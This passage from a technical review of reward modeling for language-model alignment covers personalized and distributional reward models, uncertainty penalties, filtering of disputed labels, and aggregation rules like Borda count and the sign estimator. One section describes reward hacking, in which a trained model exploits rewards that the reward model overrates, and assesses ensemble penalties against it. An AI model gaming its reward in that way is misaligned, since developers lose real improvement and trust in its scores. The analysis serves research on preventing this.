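| Bradley–Terry | 64.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 90.4 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 57.7 | 86.6 |
| PAL | 61.5 | 66.5 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 89.0 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.6 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| The paper's own method | 65.3 | 69.7 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 95.3 |

On preferences from real people, the best method beats Bradley–Terry by at most two percentage points. The largest gain, 4.9 points, is on PersonalLLM, where the preferences are simulated. VPL scores below Bradley–Terry in every column, although Poddar and colleagues reported gains of 10–25% over earlier methods on datasets with conflicting preferences. Chen (2025) reported in *PAL* 36% higher accuracy than the previous best method for new users on TL;DR, but neither comparison shows a gain close to that size.

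Even the small gains above come partly from the text features, which Cai and colleagues took from a newer model than the one behind most of their baselines. With the older features, their advantage over Bradley–Terry shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5 points on PRISM and from 1.6 to 1.2 on TL;DR. The size of the shared model seems to matter more than the raters' identities. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64.00% of new people's choices in PRISM, about three points more than a model with 0.5 billion.

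One reason for the small gains is that PRISM's users averaged only 5.7 conversations each, according to Lee and colleagues. Another is that people are inconsistent. If these raters repeat their choices only 68% of the time, as in the retest described in the second section, even a perfect model could predict only about 80% of their choices.

What one person wants also overlaps a lot with what most people want. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about the user still choose correctly 70–75% of the time. A model given the user's actual criteria scores 98–99%, which suggests that asking users what they want could help more than inferring it from a handful of choices. The score doesn't show that real people are so predictable, because the benchmark uses those same criteria to decide which answer is correct.

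Cai and colleagues also report results for the users whom each method predicts worst. On PRISM, their method's accuracy for the worst 10% of users is about 38%, and they attribute such low scores to unusual preferences. Chance could explain the scores equally well. If the method had a 64% chance of predicting each choice correctly and every user had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring 10% of users would average about 36%.

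Lee and colleagues come closest to the comparison that Halpern and colleagues omit, because they evaluate Bradley–Terry's probabilities. On PRISM, the mean squared error between the predicted probability and the person's actual choice is 0.240 for Bradley–Terry and 0.224 for their method. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.250, so neither does well. On TL;DR with 100 training pairs per person, Bradley–Terry scores 0.260, which is worse than always predicting 50%. Its probabilities are too extreme. Shrinking all its score gaps by the same factor might close much of the difference, but the comparison doesn't include that correction. The comparison also tests predictions of individual choices, not of the share of raters who prefer a response.

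Researchers could use annotator identities to check whether the functions in a calibrated ensemble resemble real people. PRISM isn't suitable, because its participants rated different responses. Reddit TL;DR has annotator identities and the 3,217 pairs with several raters that Halpern and colleagues used. Researchers could test whether any of the eight functions predicts each annotator's choices on held-out pairs better than the majority does.

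## Training a reward model that reports its own uncertainty

A pairwise-calibrated ensemble uses several reward functions to represent disagreement among raters. A single model can instead predict a distribution of scores for each response, or predict one score with an error bar. Either way, the developer gets a score and a spread, and can train more cautiously where the spread is wide. The case for caution depends on whether the spread measures estimation uncertainty or disagreement among raters.

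### What a single-score model can learn

Ordinary neural Bradley–Terry models are the baseline, and they have much less data per item than older uses of the Bradley–Terry formula. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares them with a leaderboard of 130 chatbots built from more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward-model data, raters typically compare each response only once. That is too little to estimate a separate score for each response, so a network has to predict the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text.

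Sun and colleagues prove that the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/(k + d)), where d is the length of the embedding and k is larger for smoother reward functions. With k = 4 and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, halving the bound would take 2^513 times as much data. Real networks clearly learn faster than that, but we can't tell from the theorem how much faster.

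Scores are harder to learn than probabilities when nearly all raters agree. If the true preference share is 50%, an error of half a percentage point changes the score gap by 0.02. At 99%, the same error changes it by about 0.5.

The theorem deals only with estimation uncertainty, so even a perfectly trained network can't tell the leaning, divided and mostly indifferent groups apart.

Sun and colleagues also ask whether developers need the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to rank them correctly, so they tried ordinary classifiers. These predict whether a response won its comparison without seeing the other response, and the predicted log odds serve as the score. In more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets, each reward model chose among 500 responses and a stronger "golden" reward model scored the choice. The classifiers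 usually did better than the Bradley–Terry models, which did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

This is surprising, because the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The golden model scored both responses, and a logistic curve turned the difference between the scores into the chance of a correct label. Every simulated rater thus had the same scores and made random errors, as in the leaning group, so the runs don't test how either method handles a divided group.

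The argument that only the order matters is also limited to picking the best response. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap matters too. Doubling the gap of 0.405 doesn't change which response ranks higher, but with β = 1 the trained model would write A 2.25 times as often as B instead of 1.5 times.

Developers may get more use from the finding that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than the usual comparisons between answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. Such comparisons would also help put scores for different prompts on one scale. But comparing a good recipe with a good poem may be harder for people than for a golden reward model.

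### Predicting a distribution

A distributional reward model gives each response a probability distribution over possible scores. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than a random draw from B's. When the training data consist of choices between responses, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response beats the other.

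Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, review the earlier designs. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model can predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. For two bell curves,

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)).

This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions, except that a network predicts the means and standard deviations from the text. (The same researchers showed that ordinary Bradley–Terry training on a mixed group amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count, which the next section covers.)

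Dorka's quantile reward model (2024) predicts the scores below which fixed percentages of the ratings should fall. The standard loss for the 90% quantile is nine times as large when a prediction is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction has 90% of the ratings below it. Drawing scores from the predicted quantiles of two responses then gives the probability that one is preferred to the other.

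| Model | Output for each response | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Mean and standard deviation | Only one peak |
| Quantile | Scores at fixed percentiles | Percentiles can cross, and the tails are unstable |
| Ordinal | Probability of each rating from 1 to 9 | Only nine levels |
| PRISM | Several weighted bell curves | A fixed number of curves |
| Diffusion | Random samples of the score | Needs many samples |

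The ordinal model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, needs no new layer. A prompt asks a language model to rate the response, and the reward model takes the probabilities that the language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9. If p_A(i) is the probability that A gets rating i, then

P(A beats B) = Σᵢ p_A(i) × Σ_{j<i} p_B(j).

The average rating can serve as the score in reinforcement learning. Equal ratings count for neither response, so the loss pushes the two distributions apart.

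PRISM, which Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe, has no connection with the PRISM dataset of earlier sections. It adds eight small "experts" to a frozen language model, and each expert predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every response. In the first stage of training, expert k's probability that A beats B is approximately

σ((μ_k(A) − μ_k(B)) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_k(A)² + s_k(B)²))).

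With a gap of 1 between the means, this gives 73% if both standard deviations are 0.1 and 62% if both are 2. A large standard deviation also weakens the training signal, so each expert learns mainly from the pairs it can explain. In the second stage, the experts stay fixed and a router learns how much weight to give each one for a given prompt.

Wang and colleagues train a diffusion model by adding random noise to known ratings and having the model predict that noise from the response's embedding, with squared error as the loss. To score a new response, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps. If some raters would give the response 1 and others 4, some runs should end near 1 and others near 4. The researchers run the model 32 times and use the average result as the reward.

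All these models draw the two scores independently, which real raters don't do. Suppose half the raters are generous and rate A at 9 and B at 8, while the other half are strict and rate A at 2 and B at 1. Everyone prefers A. But independent draws sometimes pair a strict rater's 2 for A with a generous rater's 8 for B, so the model predicts that only 75% prefer A. PRISM does the same in its second stage, where one expert may score the winner and another the loser. Zhou and colleagues say this gives smoother gradients, but it makes the experts unlike real raters, who each judge both responses.

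### Accuracy against Bradley–Terry

| Distributional model | Test | Bradley–Terry accuracy (%) | Distributional accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Role-play data only | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| Ordinal | Role-play and general data | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| PRISM | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| PRISM | RPR | 65.9 | 83.2 |
| PRISM | RewardBench | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| Diffusion, trained on ratings | Average over five benchmarks | 64.3 | 66.2 |
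| Diffusion, trained on pairs | Average over five benchmarks | 64.3 | 65.8 |

The ordinal model has the best-controlled comparison. Replacing its loss with Bradley–Terry's on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. In the role-play tests, though, a Bradley–Terry model with a margin added to its loss came within 0.2 points of the ordinal model. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response raised the ordinal model's scores further, to 65.4 and 70.2, but this gain comes from the extra information.

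PRISM gains 17 points on RPR, but it has an advantage over the Bradley–Terry model there. RPR reverses preferences when the context changes, and PRISM trains partly on labels that describe the context, which the Bradley–Terry model does not get. MiCRo, an earlier mixture model that also gets context labels, scores 82.2 on RPR and 78.3 on HelpSteer2, about one point below PRISM. The conflicts in these tests come from asking different questions about the same responses, such as which is funnier and which is more accurate, so the tests don't show whether the experts correspond to groups of people.

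The diffusion model reuses the encoder of a Bradley–Terry model called FsfairX, the baseline in the table, but trains on different data. Most of its gain over FsfairX comes from one benchmark, RMB, where accuracy rises from 70.2 to about 78. Without RMB, the average gain is 0.8 points for the version trained on ratings and 0.2 for the one trained on pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model of similar size, averages 76.9 on the same benchmarks. *RewardUQ* reports that Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so better data and a better starting model probably matter far more than the form of the output.

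### What the spread measures

Pairwise choices often can't determine the spread. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. The ordinal model can fit this perfectly by always rating B at 5 and giving A a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 1. It can do equally well by always rating A at 5 and giving B a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 9. The first solution suggests that people disagree about A but agree about B, and the second suggests the reverse. With bell curves, a gap of 0.25 between the means and a combined standard deviation of 1 fit exactly as well as a gap of 2.5 and a combined standard deviation of 10.

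Which of these solutions the network learns depends on patterns across prompts. If jokes get close to an even split against both strong and weak opponents, the network will learn to give jokes a wide spread. That spread reflects a real pattern in the labels. But with one label per pair, the training data doesn't include a second answer from the same person, so the spread doesn't show whether some people reliably like jokes and others reliably dislike them, or whether everyone's answers about jokes are erratic.

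The problem is especially clear in the pair-trained diffusion model, which needs ratings as training targets. Wang and colleagues invent these ratings, assigning 0.5 to the winner of each pair and −0.5 to the loser. If 60% of the labels on pairs like this one favor A, then A's target is 0.5 in 60% of cases and −0.5 in the rest. The model can learn two peaks from these targets, but the peaks only reflect the share of labels favoring A, so the leaning group would produce the same two peaks as the divided one.

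Zhou and colleagues say that PRISM separates "subjective preference", represented by the different experts, from "epistemic uncertainty", represented by their standard deviations. As evidence, they report that the average variance is 25% higher on RewardBench, which the model had not seen in training, than on HelpSteer2. However, their derivation shows that an expert's standard deviation also rises when its training data conflict. More data of the same kind would not remove that conflict, so the standard deviation reflects disagreement and inconsistency as well as a lack of knowledge.

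Of the three 2026 papers, only the one by Wang and colleagues directly compares predictions with real rating distributions. They tested the version of their model trained on ratings, using HelpSteer2 responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4. They measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. For helpfulness it was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness it was 0.85 against 1.02, but the baseline did better on the other two measures of distance.

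The model also predicted several peaks more often when raters disagreed more. For helpfulness, it did so for 38% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other and for 56% of those whose ratings differed by at least two points. About 43% of all responses are in the second group, and that share rises only to 53% among responses for which the model predicts several peaks.

No published test appears to show that the predicted spread identifies disagreement better than a Bradley–Terry probability near one half. The spread could not beat a perfectly calibrated probability at identifying disagreement over which of two responses is better, because the share of raters who prefer each response alone determines how often two random raters disagree. The spread could help where the Bradley–Terry probability is poorly calibrated, or help predict how much ratings of a single response will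 vary. Only repeated questions could show whether the spread separates divided groups from leaning ones.

In one test, Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty with such a probability instead of the spread. Their measure was 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted chance that one response beats the other, so it is highest when p is one half. When the diffusion model skipped the 30% of pairs with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A Bradley–Terry model could skip pairs by the same rule, but they do not report how well that works.

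### Confidence intervals when reliability varies

An error bar on a single score makes a more modest claim, because it is supposed to measure only estimation uncertainty. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate such intervals for raters who differ in reliability. In their model,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(t × (r(A) − r(B))),

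where t depends on the rater's traits, such as age and education. A rater with a high t nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, a rater with t = 0 guesses, and one with a negative t tends to pick the worse response. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features. The algorithm alternates between improving the weights in the reward and those in t.

The researchers call t "rationality", but it also reflects differences in taste. Suppose the divided group consists of 60 younger raters who prefer A and 40 older ones who prefer B. The model can fit their choices by giving A the higher reward and the older raters a negative t, which treats their preference for B as irrational. In the PRISM dataset, the model estimated that raters aged 55 to 64 were more rational than the baseline age group. They may have been more careful, or the fitted reward may suit their tastes better.

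In simulations with five parameters and at least 200 comparisons, the 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. The model fitted to PRISM has about 2,085 parameters and about 34,000 training comparisons. That is about 16 comparisons per parameter, compared with at least 40 in the simulations, so the simulations don't establish that the intervals for PRISM are equally reliable.

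The method for calculating intervals for the gap between two responses is also questionable. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the answers are independent because they come from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. Two copies of one answer have a gap of exactly zero, yet this formula would still give them a wide interval. In the paper's two printed examples, the estimated gaps are 0.02 and 1.55, each with an interval extending about 1.16 on either side. Only the second counts as a win, because its interval excludes zero. Calculating the variance of the difference directly would be better, as with the Vienna students' universities in the section on fitting a scale.

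### Priors that count votes

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses preference data in which some items, mainly sequences of robot actions, have far fewer comparisons than others. It describes each item's chance of beating an average item with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. If both counts start at one before any comparisons, an item that wins three comparisons out of four has an estimated chance of 67%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. For an item that wins 300 out of 400, the estimate is 75% and the standard deviation is 2 points.

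The imaginary votes also keep scores finite, whereas ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting gives an infinite score to an item that always wins. With one imaginary vote each way, an item that has won its only comparison against an average opponent gets a score of ln 2 = 0.69. An item with 100 wins and no losses gets ln 101 = 4.6.

This measure separates estimation uncertainty from disagreement better than the spreads above do. An item with 500 wins and 500 losses is controversial, but its Beta distribution is narrow because the preference share is known precisely. The main weakness is that the method learns the Beta distribution from the same comparisons it then uses to fit the reward, and counting the data twice makes the result look more certain than it should. If every response has been compared only once, as is usual for language models, the counts barely differ, so any differences in certainty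 have to come from the network.

Xu and colleagues then train a cautious policy that maximizes the average return over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%, rather than over all outcomes. They report better results than other methods in maze and robot tasks, especially in the worst cases, and also apply the method to language models.

### Penalties and reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model earns high scores without becoming better. Training searches for responses that score well, so it also finds responses that the reward model overrates. This risk is especially high for responses unlike the training data, and a penalty on uncertain rewards is meant to make the language model avoid them.

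The usual approach is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and use

average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, found that reward models can vary considerably because developers train them on small datasets with random optimization methods. Unlike the functions in a pairwise-calibrated ensemble, these models all try to learn the same scores, so their differences should shrink as the data grow.

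Even a small penalty can matter when training optimizes strongly for reward. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.405 makes the trained model write A 58 times as often as B. If the penalty lowers A's reward by 0.2 more than B's, the ratio falls to about 8.

The zero of each model's scores is arbitrary, so the standard deviation can be large even when the models agree. Suppose one model scores A and B at 0.4 and 0, and another scores them at 5.4 and 5. Both score A 0.4 higher than B, but their scores for A have a standard deviation of 3.5. *RewardUQ* avoids this by training each model to keep its scores centered on zero, a step it says developers often overlook.

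*RewardUQ* compares four methods: two kinds of ensemble, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network), and a Bayesian final layer. It scores a method higher for being confident when it is right and lower for being confident when it is wrong. The Bayesian layer does best in most settings, but not on the UltraFeedback dataset. The size and previous training of the starting model matter more than the choice of method. The study does not test whether any of the methods prevents reward hacking.

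Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how limited the protection can be. For each of 805 prompts, they chose among several responses, either by the highest estimated reward or by the highest lower end of its confidence interval. A separate reward model then graded the choices:

| Responses to choose from | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated reward | 253.0 | 294.7 | 276.2 | 258.9 | 244.3 |
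| Highest lower bound | 254.7 | 299.8 | 281.9 | 261.6 | 249.7 |

Both rows fall by about 50 points between 40 and 128 responses, even though having more responses to choose from should help. This is what would happen if the reward model were increasingly choosing responses it had mistakenly scored too high. The lower bound scores about five points higher at 128 responses but does not prevent the fall. Wang and colleagues tried a similar rule, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the diffusion model's average, and gained at most 0.4 percentage points.

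An ensemble penalty fails when all the models make the same mistake, because their scores then agree and the penalty is small. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some mistakes. *RewardUQ* cites a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

PRISM appears to do better. Zhou and colleagues trained three language models with different rewards and report that the Bradley–Terry reward's win rate collapsed after an early peak, while PRISM's stayed stable. The trained models' scores on Arena-Hard v2.0, a separate benchmark, were:

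| Reward used in training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| PRISM, weighted average score | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |
| PRISM, full distribution | 3.75 | 6.55 | 20.2 |

Zhou and colleagues credit the uncertainty information for the difference between the last two rows. But the full version also uses a different reward, the probability that the new response beats a fixed baseline response. A probability can't exceed 1, so the language model gains little by pushing an already high score higher. A Bradley–Terry model can produce the same kind of reward, σ(r(new) − r(baseline)). Without a comparison to that version, it isn't clear how much the distribution contributes.

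A language model trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for one trained with FsfairX. The reward was apparently just the average of the diffusion model's samples, so their spread doesn't seem to explain the higher score either.

Penalizing a spread that includes disagreement also moves training toward responses that nobody feels strongly about, because it penalizes a response that 60 people love and 40 dislike in the same way as one unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Some developers may want this effect, but they should choose it deliberately.

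### Dropping disputed examples

A simpler response to uncertainty is to filter out examples with high uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) argues that developers can do this because high uncertainty makes a reward unreliable whether it comes from noise in the data or gaps in the model's knowledge, which the paper acknowledges are usually hard to tell apart.

Like consensus filters for raters, this filtering suits questions of fact but not questions of taste, where it removes the examples that show what people disagree about. Wang and colleagues found that MultiPref raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs when asked which response was better overall, while 87% of harmlessness judgments were fully consistent. Dropping every pair with opposing votes would remove nearly half the data on overall quality but much less of the data on harmlessness.

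Filtering also exaggerates how much people agree on the pairs that remain. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, four raters judge each such pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. About 16% of the pairs survive, and 84% of those favor A. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁴, so the Bradley–Terry gap quadruples from 0.405 to 1.62. Every other gap also quadruples, so training on the filtered data has the same effect as dividing β by four. The same arithmetic applies to four AI judges that err independently. Judges trained on similar data tend to share biases, which makes their unanimity even weaker evidence.

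*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ties and "slightly better" labels that ordinary training discards or simplifies. Counting a tie as half a win for each response avoids exaggerating the gap between them, but a group that is indifferent then gets the same score as one that is evenly split, so the developer should also keep the individual answers.

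## Combining raters who disagree into one training reward

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or policy. A developer would need one even if they knew exactly how much every rater valued every response. Those utilities show who gains and who loses from a response, but the rule determines how many small gains make up for one large loss.

Suppose three groups value four responses on a shared scale from 0 to 10:

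| Response | Group 1 (55% of raters) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (15%) | Average | Lowest | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 0 | 5.20 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 5 |

Five common rules give five different results:

- Average utility favors B.
- Majority preference favors A, which at least 55% of raters prefer to each of the others.
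- Protecting the worst-off group favors C.
- A low quantile favors D. Here it is the 20th percentile, the highest utility that at least 80% of raters reach.
- A proportional policy writes each group's favorite as often as the group's size warrants, so A 55% of the time, B 30% and C 15%.

### Arguments for each rule

The classic argument for average utility comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) summarizes its assumptions: individuals and society both choose rationally between gambles, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society must then maximize the sum of individual utilities. Neslo and Cooke would presumably reject the assumption that society chooses rationally between gambles, since they hold that a group has no utility function.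 A developer can still choose to maximize average utility, but that decision doesn't express a group preference.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give a different argument in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Choices don't determine the zero point of anyone's utilities, so we could add 10 to all of Group 3's utilities without contradicting its choices. The worst-off rule would switch from C to D, but the average would still favor B because every response's average would rise by the same amount. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages are immune to such changes. Unequal weights would need a special justification, which leaves the plain average.

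The average has a similar problem, though, because it depends on the unit chosen for each group's utilities. Tripling Group 1's utilities would make A the best response on average. The Bradley–Terry formula sets a common unit by assuming that everyone is equally error-prone, so a utility gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the better response. But a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can give the same answers.

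Majority preference avoids these problems because it doesn't require comparing one person's utilities with another's. Coyne treats majority rule as the default when raters have the authority to decide how a system behaves. People have more reason to accept losing a vote if there are many votes and they can expect to win others. This defense is weaker for a minority that loses on nearly every prompt. Majority preferences can also form a cycle.

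The worst-off rule suits cases where a bad response does serious harm, since slightly better answers for other people don't compensate the person harmed. However, one rater who dislikes everything can determine the result. A low quantile avoids this by ignoring the lowest values, but some of those values may belong to a real minority. In the table, the low quantile selects a response that Group 3 finds worthless.

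*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2026) develops the proportional approach. Pairwise shares usually fit several populations, so its method first infers which group sizes the comparisons allow, then constructs a policy that reflects them. The method also limits how far a group can manipulate the result. Proportionality gives every group some influence, but it can be inefficient. In the table, the proportional policy has an average utility of 4.07, compared with 5.20 for always writing B, and Group 3 gets its favorite only 15% of the time.

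### The Borda count

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to raters who disagree is already using an aggregation rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons each response wins.

To see why, let μ(y) be how often response y appears in the comparisons and p(x, y) the share of raters who prefer x to y. Suppose the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently and gives each response its own score. At the scores that fit best,

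Σᵧ μ(y) p(x, y) = Σᵧ μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is x's Borda count. The right side rises with r(x), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Bradley–Terry can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. Bradley–Terry therefore puts B first.

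*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a failure. One of its axioms requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted scores should reproduce it. Another requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for every response satisfies the second axiom if raters compare all pairs equally often. The model can violate that axiom when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, because the weights that best fit the other pairs may reverse a unanimous preference. Such a reversal is hard to defend under any rule, but violating the first axiom seems less serious. In the example, B is everyone's first or second choice and 40% of raters rank A last, so B may well have the higher average utility.

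A bigger problem, which no amount of data corrects, is that the Borda count depends on which responses the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups. One values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, Bradley–Terry also ranks the second highest. If the third makes up 4%, Bradley–Terry ranks the first response highest, although nobody's preferences have changed.

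They also argue that the Borda count promotes mediocrity. In their example, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but Bradley–Terry ranks the medium one first. The effect is small, because the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Even with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, a model that wrote all three equally often before training would afterwards write the medium summary only about 1.14 times as often as either of the others. Training on the true averages would make each of the others 28 times as common as the medium one. The main fault is therefore that Bradley–Terry gives too little weight to the strong preferences for long and short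 summaries.

### Seventy against thirty

The same fault can make training favor a response that does more harm than good. Suppose a developer is considering replacing a standard response with a new one. For 70% of people the new response is better by 1, and for the other 30% it is worse by 4. The average change is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, the share of choices that favor the new response is

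0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

About 52% of choices favor the new response, so Bradley–Terry scores it 0.07 higher than the standard one. With β = 0.1, a model that initially wrote the two responses equally often would, after training on these scores, write the new one about twice as often as the standard one. If it were trained on the true average instead, it would write the standard response about 148 times as often as the new one.

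Aouad and colleagues prove a general version, in which the minority's loss can be as large as we like. If the loss is 100 instead of 4, the average change falls to −29.3, but 51.2% of choices still favor the new response. People who lose 4 already reject it 98% of the time, so the count barely changes when those who lose 100 reject it every time.

Strong preferences do have some influence. Everyone in the majority prefers the new response, but they choose it only 73% of the time because their preference is mild. If they gained 0.5 from it instead of 1, they would choose it 62% of the time, and its share of all choices would fall to 44%. The share of choices therefore mixes how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it.

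Methods that use only these shares can't distinguish the two. Two-item probabilistic inversion gives the new response a mean utility of 0.506 and the standard one 0.494, the same values it would give if everyone gained 0.07 from the new response. A perfectly calibrated ensemble gives 51.7% of its weight to reward functions that favor the new response. Neither method has data on how strongly each person prefers one response to the other. Ranking the new response first is correct under majority rule, since 70% of people prefer it, but wrong if the developer wants to maximize average utility.

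Aouad and colleagues also show how the distortion arises when the reward is a weighted sum of text features. They assume that the differences in features between paired responses follow a bell curve. Bradley–Terry training then recovers a weighted average of people's feature weights, pointing in the same direction as

E[w(θ) θ], with w(θ) = E[σ′(x·θ)].

Here θ is one person's list of feature weights, x is the difference in features between two responses, and σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the variance of that person's choice. The variance is 0.197 when the utility gap is 1 and 0.018 when the gap is 4. People with strong preferences answer more predictably, so they get less weight.

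Their formula implies that a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, although they conclude that people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit. The weight w shrinks in proportion to the strength of the preference, so w times θ levels off without going to zero. Compared with a person whose utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1, someone with the same tastes but four times the strength has about 1.8 times as much influence on the result, and no strength can raise this above about 1.9 times. Some developers might consider this limit on each person's influence a safeguard against fanatics.

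### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the log loss with a count of the comparisons in which the chosen response scores above the rejected one. Their sign estimator picks the scores that maximize this count, regardless of the size of the gap between the two scores.

This recovers the ranking by average utility if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for any two responses A and B, people's utility gaps are spread equally on both sides of the average gap. If the average gap is zero, every person who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way, so the choices split evenly. If the average gap favors A, the whole distribution shifts toward A, and more than half of the choices favor A.

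A mixed logit model in which tastes follow a bell curve satisfies this assumption. The 70/30 group doesn't, because its majority lies 1.5 above the average gap and its minority lies 3.5 below it. The sign estimator ranks the new response first, as Bradley–Terry does, because 52% of choices favor it.

The two methods agree on any single pair but differ when one set of feature weights has to fit many pairs. Bradley–Terry fits the size of every preference share and may get the order wrong as a result, even when preferences are symmetric. The sign estimator fits only which side of 50% each share falls on.

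Optimizing the count exactly is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. Their upper bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. The method doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, so the developer has to set it relative to the penalty.

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers then fitted feature weights to each simulated person's estimates, treated those weights as the person's true preferences, and used them to generate choices.

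| Variance of people's feature weights | Angle from the true average: Bradley–Terry | Angle: sign estimator | Disagreement with the average preference: Bradley–Terry | Disagreement: sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times as large | 66° | 43° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 12 times as large | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The abstract rounds the main result to a fall in disagreement from 12% to 8%, and the text gives the angles as 63° and 41°. The text describes a 40% reduction in disagreement, but the figures in the table give 29%. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts people into two, three or five types, even though that method uses information about which answers came from the same person.

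These are useful gains from changing only the loss function, but they may not come mainly from handling disagreement better. Multiplying the variance by 12 raises Bradley–Terry's angle only from 63° to 74°, so much of the original 63° probably has another cause, such as the difficulty of estimating 2,880 feature weights. A test in which all the simulated people had the same preferences would show whether it does. The simulated people also agreed more than real people might. Any two of them differed by an average of ten percentage points in their chance of preferring the first response in a random pair.

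### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training attains. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had.

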